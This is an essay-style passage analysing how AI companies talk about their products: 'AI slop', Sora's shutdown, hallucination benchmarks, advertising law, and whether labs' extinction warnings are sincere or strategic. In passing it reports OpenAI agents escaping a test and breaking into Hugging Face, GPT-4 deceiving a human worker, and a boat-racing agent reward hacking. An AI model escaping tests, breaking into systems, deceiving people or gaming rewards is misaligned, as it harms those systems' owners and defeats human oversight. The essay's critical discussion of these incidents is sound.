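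Roslansky was talking about a paperwork loop in which one machine writes and another reads while nobody thinks. He said nothing about AI endangering anyone. IT之家's *微软高管示警* (2026), a Chinese report published the next day, translates his phrase as 恶性循环, "vicious circle", which is less vivid but can't be misread as a warning about such danger. He warned that careless use of AI could become "a very expensive way to avoid writing and reading", and asked people to add their own perspective and experience, not to stop using it.

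In Windows Central's *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"*, Jez Corden called Roslansky's post an "oddly oblivious self-own" because Microsoft sells the tools. Corden then took the doom loop to be about model collapse, in which models deteriorate by learning from other models' output, but Roslansky had been complaining about a document, not training data.

Corden's article also mentions that LinkedIn had removed a button offering to "enhance" users' posts with AI, and that the head of Xbox, Asha Sharma, had repeatedly called poor products "AI slop", including Microsoft's own gaming Copilot. By 30 July, seven months after Nadella hoped to get beyond the argument, LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary, had begun letting readers report a post with the option "Seems like AI slop" and had introduced a classifier to keep such posts out of recommendations, according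 to IT之家.

### Altman on bad writing

Altman made the most direct admission at a developer town hall in January 2026. In response to a complaint that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, wrote "unwieldy" and "hard to read" prose compared with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, he said, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said later versions would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date.

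He then partly took the confession back. He said OpenAI had decided, "I think for good reason", to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected one thing for another. If OpenAI made that trade-off for good reason, it did not exactly screw up, unless the writing suffered more than it expected. Its marketing supports his account of the choice. Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, but promoted GPT-5.2 for spreadsheets, presentations and code. Customers could have guessed from this where the effort had gone, but not that the writing had got worse.

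Futurism's *Regression to Mean* connected the admission with a perception that language models were reaching a plateau. Altman instead cited priorities as the explanation, and the mathematical proofs that AI produced later in the year largely refute the plateau theory.

### What OpenAI promised about Sora

OpenAI's assurances about Sora concerned the effects of filling a feed with AI content. On 30 September 2025 the company released a video model, Sora 2, with an app for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, a week earlier. Some OpenAI staff were uneasy. KnowTechie quotes John Hallman, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that "AI-based feeds are scary", though he thought the team had worked hard to design this one responsibly.

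OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), named "RL-sloptimized feeds" as a concern. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding it for its results, so a feed rewarded for holding attention may learn to show whatever keeps people scrolling. "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed," the company wrote. By default, the feed would favour people the user knew and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI added that it might remove low-quality "engagement bait", but it also listed views, likes and comments among the signals it might use to choose videos. Using those signals is consistent with not optimizing for time spent, but it is also roughly how the feeds OpenAI wanted to improve on choose videos.

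In *Sora 2*, Altman feared that everyone might end up "sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". As a test, he said most users should feel, looking back over the past six months, that their lives were better for having used the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would "discontinue offering the service". Few of the industry's conditional commitments are this specific about the measure, the period and the consequence. The commitment is weaker because Altman did not say who would survey the users or whether anyone outside OpenAI would see the answers. A few lines later, he offered to help users who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", which is hard to reconcile with the test.

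OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the service ended on 26 April. The company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, and a spokesperson told Engadget that the team would continue its research on simulating the world, for use in robotics. Forbes estimated that the videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal over its characters, but the deal fell through before any money changed hands.

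OpenAI did discontinue the service, but not because of the pledge. It announced the decision six days before even the first users had been using the app for six months, and the reasons it gave had nothing to do with whether users' lives were better.

### Candour, blame and salesmanship

Observers read these statements as candour, as blaming users, as lowering expectations, or as preparing for the next sale. It helps to look at whom each speaker held responsible and what solution they proposed.

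Altman held his own company responsible, so the charge of blaming users does not fit him. He risked little by admitting the fault, since users had already noticed it, but he could have disputed it and didn't. The admission was candid, even though he also used it to promise a better model and so prepare a sale.

The charge of blaming users fits Nadella better. TechSpot reports his view that how people apply AI matters more than the power of any model, which implies that poor results are largely the fault of whoever applied it badly. Techdirt's writer objected that this dodges the responsibility of the rich companies that set AI's course. However, Nadella also called the matter "the product design question we need to debate and answer", and designing products is Microsoft's job. Business Chief took him to be redirecting a polarised conversation. At Davos his remedy was more plainly commercial,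 and PC Gamer highlighted his statement that "every firm has to start by using it". If permission depends on usefulness, and usefulness depends on use, his warning amounts to advice to buy AI, though the warning may still be correct.

Roslansky complained about how people use the tools and proposed that they use them more thoughtfully, which would not reduce Microsoft's sales. LinkedIn's removal of the "enhance" button is better evidence of candour than his post, because the company was treating its own tool as part of the problem.

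A wish to lower expectations is the weakest explanation, because people who want the public to expect less do not usually make claims as ambitious as OpenAI's. At Sora's launch, the company conceded that the model "makes plenty of mistakes", but in the same post it compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the generation of model behind the first ChatGPT, and Altman wrote that creativity might be about to go through "a Cambrian explosion".

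### What tests found in late 2026

None of these speakers gave a figure for the quality of his company's output. Outside testers have published some.

The firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. The rate measures how often, when a model couldn't answer correctly, it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

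A rate of 59% is a share of the questions the model did not get right, not of all its answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the other 20. It gives about 12 false answers and says it does not know 8 times. A second model that gets only 40 right, with a rate of 11%, gives about 7 false answers and says it does not know 53 times. A hospital might prefer the second model because it gives fewer false answers, but a quiz team would prefer the first because it gets twice as many right. A developer could truthfully advertise either model as the more reliable one.

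For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In hand grading against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, which are standardised tests, so a customer comparing benchmark scores would have missed the gap.

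Besides making errors, the models in Epoch's research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Roslansky disliked similar things in his document. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If that holds generally, an office that lets AI check its AI-written documents will approve a good deal of slop. Epoch is one small organisation with its own kind of work and its own idea of a good employee, so the scores may not apply to a law firm or a factory.

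Companies usually praise a new model by comparing it with their earlier ones, and such praise can be true even if the model falls short of a competent employee on every task. Search Engine Journal notes, for example, that OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as its most capable series yet for professional work.

### Why accuracy is easier to check than extinction

Testers can check a claim about accuracy because AI systems produce many outputs. They can mark a thousand outputs right or wrong and count the results. If the claim is false, they will soon find out, and someone else can repeat the test.

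Extinction can happen at most once, so outsiders cannot estimate its probability by counting how often it occurs. If it happens, nobody will be left to check whether a warning was right. If a leader puts the chance at 10% and humanity survives, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because the leader thought survival was the most likely outcome. Outsiders can test some of the steps that could lead to extinction, such as whether a model can break into a computer network.

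Accuracy can be hard to check, though, especially when the claimed error rate is tiny. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, a tester needs about 300,000 outputs in a row without one. Whoever makes the claim also has to define what counts as an error. For blandness, testers have no set of correct answers to compare outputs against. They could still examine Altman's hope for better prose by showing readers unlabelled passages from the old and new models and asking which they prefer, but this would measure the readers' taste.

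### Puffery and claims with numbers in them

United States law similarly distinguishes factual claims from puffery, which is praise of a product too vague to be treated as a factual claim. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, because nobody can measure whether a pizza is better. OpenAI's hope that Sora would bring "a lot of joy, creativity and connection" also looks like puffery. The statement "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed" does not, because it describes how a piece of software works, and anyone with access to the software could find it false. This makes it riskier to say than the hope about joy and creativity, even though it is more modest.

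Regulators have acted against several smaller companies over specific claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought two of the cases below, and the attorney general of Texas brought one.

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% on general text | No claims of effectiveness without reliable evidence; emails to customers; compliance reports |
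| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its summaries of patients' records had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | State investigators concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate | Explain how it defines and calculates such figures, or have an independent auditor confirm them; warn customers of harmful uses |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024–25) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | The FTC alleged that it never tested whether the output matched a human lawyer's | $193,000; notices to past subscribers; no such claims without evidence |

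Workado's claim was the simplest case. A detector that is right 98% of the time should make about two mistakes in 100 texts, and one that makes 47 is hardly better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector as trained on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model could effectively classify only academic text. The 98% figure may therefore have fairly described accuracy on some other task.

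The Pieces case depended on how the company defined a severe hallucination. At least four Texas hospitals were using the product, and they could not judge the company's figure without knowing that definition. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. The FTC took DoNotPay's slogan as a promise a company can test, that the service could substitute for a lawyer, even though the slogan sounds like puffery.

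Advertisers in the United States need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC only had to allege that DoNotPay had never checked the quality of its documents, not prove that the documents were bad. No one has to run a test before warning of extinction, and the laws on statements about catastrophic risk work differently.

### Can poor output and great power go together?

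Some critics see a contradiction between what AI companies say about their models' power and the quality of what they sell. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Newport contrasted Altman's 2021 prediction that thinking software would transform the economy with what he saw as OpenAI's bet on advertisements next to AI slop. The argument is that OpenAI would not need to bother with funny videos if it really expected to transform the economy.

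Sora's closure weakens this argument about what OpenAI believed. OpenAI shut Sora down within six months of launch to save computing power for work it thought more important. At launch, it had also said that its only current plan for making money from the app was to charge for extra videos when demand was high. But the critics are right that a company's products are some evidence of its expectations, and OpenAI spent heavily on Sora for half a year.

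The wider contradiction disappears if models are good at some tasks and bad at others, as Nadella's "jagged edges" implies. People judge everyday output by its typical quality, so a dull report is a failure even if the next one would have been brilliant. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need to write well, because a model trying to break into a computer system needs to succeed only once and can check whether it got in. The same is true of a model searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

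Altman's explanation of GPT-5.2 suggests that some of this unevenness is deliberate. OpenAI focused on reasoning and coding and let the writing get worse. Reasoning and coding matter most for cyberattacks and for building better AI, so a company with these priorities could release a model that writes worse than its predecessor but is more dangerous. Errors in a powerful system can also cause harm. Guessing when it doesn't know the answer makes a model annoying to chat with, but dangerous if it is running a hospital's records.

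The admission and the warning conflict only where they concern the same ability. Amodei's forecast that AI may soon build its own successor concerns research, where Epoch found that models reused old ideas and missed the main findings. METR, however, attributed most of the recent acceleration in AI to AI's own contribution. Epoch and METR can both be right if models help researchers greatly by writing code and running experiments quickly while people still choose what to try. But a model building its successor without human involvement would have to make those choices well itself, and according to Epoch's evidence, the models of November 2026 did not.

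## Why would a company warn about its own product?

A model that writes dull reports can still be dangerous, but that does not explain why the company selling it would say so. Most companies play down the risks of their products. In April 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain remarked, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, that McDonald's never announces a burger so frighteningly delicious that it would be unethical to sell it. Some observers think AI companies warn about their products because they are worried, while others think the companies want customers, favourable laws, less expensive competition, protection from blame or better recruits. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts different behaviour by companies and their staff, so that behaviour can be evidence for or against each.

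### Building what one fears

The simplest explanation is that the people giving the warnings believe them. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. In the same speech, he called himself "a true technology optimist" who expects AI to go further than almost anyone thinks, and also said he was "deeply afraid".

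A developer who fears AI that much could still have a reason to build it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He also argued that if one company quit, rivals would build AI nearly as fast anyway. If so, a careful company that quit would not stop AI from being built, and would lose its chance to study the strongest models and influence other developers. If it stays, caution makes it fall behind its rivals, so it asks for rules that bind them too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

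The argument depends on whether a careful company lowers the overall risk by joining the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if careless developers lead and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company then makes the world safer by joining, and its staff can truthfully say that they are building something with a 10% chance of killing everyone. But if one more competitor makes all the others hurry, the risk might rise to 17%, and the company should have stayed out. Nobody can measure what the risk would be if Anthropic had never been founded.

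In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport did not dispute that the belief was sincere, but objected that carrying on was immoral. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI when American law does not let them build nuclear weapons and Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern the factories. His answer is a good reason not to treat AI exactly like a bomb, but a weak reason to leave it in private hands.

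The belief may also be partly self-serving, since every company in a race can tell itself that its rivals are worse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. People can sincerely hold a belief partly because it lets them keep their jobs.

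### Danger as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims but presents the promised benefits as threats. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating, as a warning, what Meta would like investors to believe about its advertising.

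Vinsel was therefore originally criticising the critics. The LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning work on law and economics, uses the idea this way when it complains that even politicians sceptical of the industry, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, have accepted the industry's story of imminent transformation. Vice applied the idea to the sellers in a podcast with Vinsel, describing tales of ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

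The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and that they draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* summarises *The AI Con* (2025), in which Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call doom scenarios an especially clever type of hype.

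A warning can promote a product better than a boast, because customers discount a company's praise of its own product but may take a warning as a reluctant admission that the product is powerful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's testing and failures, includes a much-repeated story about the model deceiving a human worker but omits the prompts and interventions people used to help it (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The magazine compares such cards to the side effects listed in a drug advertisement, except that the companies volunteer them, and calls the resulting stories perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission is better evidence than most for the marketing explanation, because it made the product seem more frightening than the full facts did.

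A warning can bring a company free publicity. When news agencies reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had called for a pause, Bode called the coverage "a lot of free marketing" in *Selling You The End Of The World*, and pointed out that the company's post was mostly about software that can now build other software. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated its chatbot Claude on the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because a company that updates its product constantly will usually publish an essay close to an update.

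In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, so by late 2026 the word "unsubstantiated" no longer fitted the companies' claims about how powerful their models are. The break-in doesn't show that AI could cause extinction. The warnings could also still be advertising, since advertisements can be true.

### Who gains from a frightened public?

Companies that sell AI should welcome warnings about it if the warnings help sales, but Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, complained about them in June 2026. In a Wall Street Journal interview, reported in Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*, he objected to companies telling people that "all white-collar jobs are gone", that "this could even be a weapon", and that they will use all the power to build data centres. Bellamy (2026), in *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad*, took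 him to mean that the industry was being too honest.

Nadella's objection was that a company that has just told people it will take their jobs is badly placed to ask for their electricity. He did not mention extinction. He also disliked the future that other companies were describing, not just their descriptions. In an essay of 14 June, which the Miami Herald quotes, he wrote that there was "no societal permission" for AI that hollows out entire industries.

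Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker made the broader complaint in August. Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the public's negative view of AI, which he said had contributed to opposition to data centres and was making business difficult. Amodei replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. His reply weakens one argument for his sincerity, which is that he gives warnings even though they hurt his business. If his warnings have done little to turn the public against AI, they have hurt his business less than Baker supposes.

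Nadella has interests of his own. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* describes Microsoft's alternative as cheaper models and more control for customers, which is easier to sell when people distrust the AI giants. His complaint also applied to Microsoft, whose AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had recently claimed that AI would soon perform most professional tasks.

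Even if Nadella and Baker are right about the harm, the marketing explanation could still be true. A frightening model may impress its developer's investors and large customers, while the hostility it arouses affects every company that wants to build a data centre. Warnings could therefore help Anthropic and hurt Microsoft. The complaints do count against the simpler idea that talk of danger is a campaign that benefits the whole industry.

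Pledging to slow down may also hurt Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that buy from them were uneasy after the two companies pledged in September to pace development. A business that builds its product on another company's model wants that model to keep improving, so a promise to slow down is poor advertising to such customers.

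### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all." He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

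Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had a financial interest in AI. But his post accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which would be a strange way for a shareholder to try to make money. Others had left AI companies over safety before him, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement of this kind since 2023. Axios points out that researchers who left Google had worked there for years and had presumably already received their shares.

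According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, but not fake, and said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. The Daily Wire dismissed the episode as a pitch for regulation. Coxon did want regulation, but most people who thought an industry might kill them would want it regulated.

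The replies from Coxon's colleagues are more directly relevant to the companies' motives. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". No marketing department would choose that sentence, because it admits to customers that the company cannot yet control what it intends to build.

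Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the warnings were exaggerated to boost sales, the people who knew the product best should be less worried than the company's public statements suggest, but these accounts describe the opposite.

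These accounts come from people who chose to work at AI companies, though, and someone who finds the danger silly is less likely to apply for a job in alignment. Their sincerity also doesn't make them right. Axios, which had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked", still called the warnings impossible to validate. Bender could accept that Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are sincere and reply that they have come to believe their industry's hype.

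### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

Some of the same people gave warnings when they had no product. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published a blog post about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system found that it could score more by driving in circles, hitting the same targets and repeatedly setting the boat on fire, than by finishing the race. Clark recalls Amodei saying, "I love this boat," and adding that it explained the safety problem. OpenAI was then a year-old non-profit with nothing on sale. The post describes a small technical failure, far less serious than extinction, but it shows that Clark and Amodei were already publicly worried about AI pursuing the wrong goal.

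According to Germain's BBC article, Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The idea is much older than the industry. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

The early warnings are good evidence against the theory that companies made up the danger to sell chatbots. They don't rule out self-interest, because OpenAI, as a young non-profit, needed donors and researchers and attracted both by promising to make AI safe. They also don't show why anyone repeats a warning today, since a person may sincerely believe something for years before discovering that it is good for business.

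### Sacks against Clark

The day after Clark published his speech in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a firm in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

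The charge rests on the fact that testing, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. If they come to $20 million a year, that is about 0.03% of revenue for a company taking in $65 billion, as Anthropic was on course to do by August 2026, but 20% for a company taking in $100 million. A rule that appears to burden the leader can therefore protect it from competition. If Anthropic wants this protection, it should favour rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

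Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The dispute was largely about SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblowers that Anthropic had supported. OpenAI did not say it could "live with it" until the law had passed. Clark compared the law to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

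A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave the best reply to Sacks. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so the company taking in $100 million would be exempt, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This second point is weaker, because it applies to startups that build apps on Claude but not to those that train rivals to it.

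Sacks's charge fits some later proposals better than it fits SB 53. The computing-power threshold in Amodei's June 2026 plan for compulsory tests could apply to a young company that spends most of its money on one large model. The blogger Rod Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that a training run costing $100 million is a trivial expense for Anthropic and "a company-killer at a startup". In August Amodei said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. A startup that can afford such a run is also not very small, and if the danger comes from powerful models, exempting it would defeat the purpose of the tests.

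In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how some people can support a law on moral grounds while others support it out of self-interest. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays because they thought it was wrong, which gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public. Bootleggers also wanted the ban, because it removed their legal competitors for a day. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this model to AI and cast chief executives who stood to gain from regulation as the bootleggers.

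Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but a single AI company can be both. Anthropic could sincerely fear AI's risks and also profit from a law that harms its competitors, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. Sacks treated the fear as a tool of the strategy, but his argument about costs doesn't depend on the fear being fake.

Critics can have interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. It asked the same about Anthropic, which expressed fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. If Anthropic's plan was regulatory capture, it had gone badly by June 2026, when the government temporarily restricted foreign access to one of the company's own models, Fable 5. Trent reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun said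 sarcastically that the fear-mongering had finally paid off.

### A slower race could be cheaper

Four days after Amodei's September essay, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Each new model costs a great deal to train and loses much of its value once a rival releases a better one, so if every company slowed down, each could earn money from its existing models for longer.

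The analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that safety is the motive. He thinks that models have improved faster than everything that has to keep up with them, leaving the companies with several gaps, which he calls "overhangs", and that slower progress would give the companies time to close them. He had earlier argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be unusually profitable because their models worked best inside the companies' own software. He is now less sure, partly because Nadella told him that Microsoft runs many companies' models through a single system of its own. If a company's model is easy to replace, the company has reason to want time to build something harder to replace.

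This explanation is hard to test because sincere fear would lead a company to make the same request. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence over safety, so a company seeking profit and one worried about the risks would both ask for a joint slowdown with government approval. Trent calls such an arrangement "a cartel with a chaplain". Companies that agree to compete less usually have good-sounding reasons, which is part of why antitrust law exists.

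The timing of the companies' own pauses helps somewhat in answering this question. Kahn reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI attributed the new controls to the break-in and to the "critical" cybersecurity risk of an unreleased model. Anthropic later paused releases of new frontier models, which meant giving up sales that a company trying to earn more from its products would want to keep. Its revenue was also running at more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, so the race was not ruining it financially. All of this is consistent with Thompson's view that the companies are both sincere and lucky.

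### Blame and recruitment

A company might also warn to protect itself. If one of its models later causes a disaster, it can say that it described the danger and asked for rules, but governments did nothing. A company with this motive would give broad, frequent warnings on the record and always name someone else who ought to act, and many of the industry's warnings fit this description.

A warning is risky as legal protection, though, because it also proves that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. A warning label can help against a customer who chose to take the risk, but people whose hospital loses power in an AI-run cyberattack made no such choice. A company also has no need to prepare an excuse for human extinction, because no one would be left to blame it. The wish to avoid blame can explain warnings about cyberattacks or lost jobs much better than it can explain Hubinger's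 10%.

Warnings may also attract staff. Trent writes that talk of doom combines "a valuation narrative, a talent narrative, and a legislative narrative". Few people have the skills to train frontier models, and those who fear AI will prefer an employer that shares the fear. Amodei openly uses Anthropic's safety practices as an advantage in hiring. But this works only while recruits believe the company, and they see far more of it than the public does. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and left within four months. A company that fakes concern to attract worried people is hiring those most likely to expose it, so recruitment gives a company a selfish reason to be at least partly sincere.

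### Sincerity in second place

Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, believes that Amodei means what he says, though he does not believe the same of Altman or Musk. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, warned of catastrophe. Karpf objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

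Karpf calls the three steps of the September plan "potentially good ideas" but thinks they all benefit Anthropic. If the government required every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, Anthropic would spend little to comply, while its rivals would have to change. This capture argument is better than Sacks's because it concerns competitors of similar size, which an exemption for small companies does not protect. It also applies to pacing, since a limit on how fast models may improve tends to keep the leader in the lead.

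Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The six-week delay in pretraining that Anthropic announced in November, after Karpf wrote, is some evidence against this, since it applied to Anthropic alone and gave rivals time to catch up. The evidence is not strong, because six weeks is short and Anthropic kept control of when the delay ends. Karpf also objects that Amodei favours only regulation that helps Anthropic. He prefers former FTC head Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In his November essay, Amodei opposed weakening companies' existing liability, which partly answers this objection.

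Karpf is right to separate commercial ambition from insincerity. A company can sincerely believe its own warnings and still put commercial goals first, just as plenty of people believe they should exercise more and don't. But investors, voters and regulators usually need to know what a company will do when safety becomes expensive, and its sincere beliefs will not always determine that.

### When the motive matters

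A proposal can be good whatever its author's motive. If a locksmith warns of burglaries, we can check the burglary figures whether or not the locksmith wants to sell locks. Kahn takes this approach to the dispute between Amodei and Sacks. Sacks had said that an AI agency would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and that although big chains probably do find it easier to comply, the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison has limits, since an AI model, unlike a restaurant, can become obsolete while it waits for approval. But Kahn and Sacks are both arguing about what the agency would do, and neither argument depends on why Amodei wants one.

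A company's motive matters more when outsiders have to take its word. People outside Anthropic can't look up how dangerous its unreleased models are the way they can look up burglary figures, so they have to judge partly by the credibility of the people reporting on those models. This is one of the better reasons for having embedded evaluators, who could expose a company that exaggerated its models' danger as well as one that hid it.

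Knowing who benefits can also show which details to check. Karpf asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. If Anthropic pays them well, they depend on its money, and if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them, they will soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Paying evaluators from a common fund that no company controls would reduce their dependence on Anthropic, but it would not stop them from wanting to work there.

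## How can outsiders tell whether a call for caution is meant?

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, so they must infer them from what it says and does. Economists who study this problem ask who else would have said or done the same thing. If a careless company would publish the same essay as a careful one, readers learn little from the essay about which kind of company wrote it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

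Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct downside for the speaker, who could make it whether or not it were true. It can still carry information. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an adviser who knows something and a listener who acts on the advice. The adviser wants the listener to do somewhat more, or somewhat less, than the facts justify. They showed that the listener can believe only imprecise messages, which become less precise as the two sides' interests move apart.

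Their best-known example applies easily to AI. Suppose the danger lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the public wants precautions that exactly match it. A company knows the danger but wants precautions 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would burden its rivals. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to each, so the public stops believing them. The company can credibly convey, at most, whether the danger is below or above 0.3. At exactly 0.3 it wants precautions of 0.4, and the public would choose 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the higher one. Both miss by the same amount, so the company has no reason to lie. Once the gap in interests reaches 0.25, the public can learn nothing from what the company says.

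On this model, if someone thinks, as Sacks does, that Anthropic's interests are far from the public's, they should ignore its warnings rather than treat them as evidence that the danger is small. Someone who thinks the interests differ a little can learn from the warnings that the company considers the danger serious, but not whether it really puts the risk at 10% or 25%.

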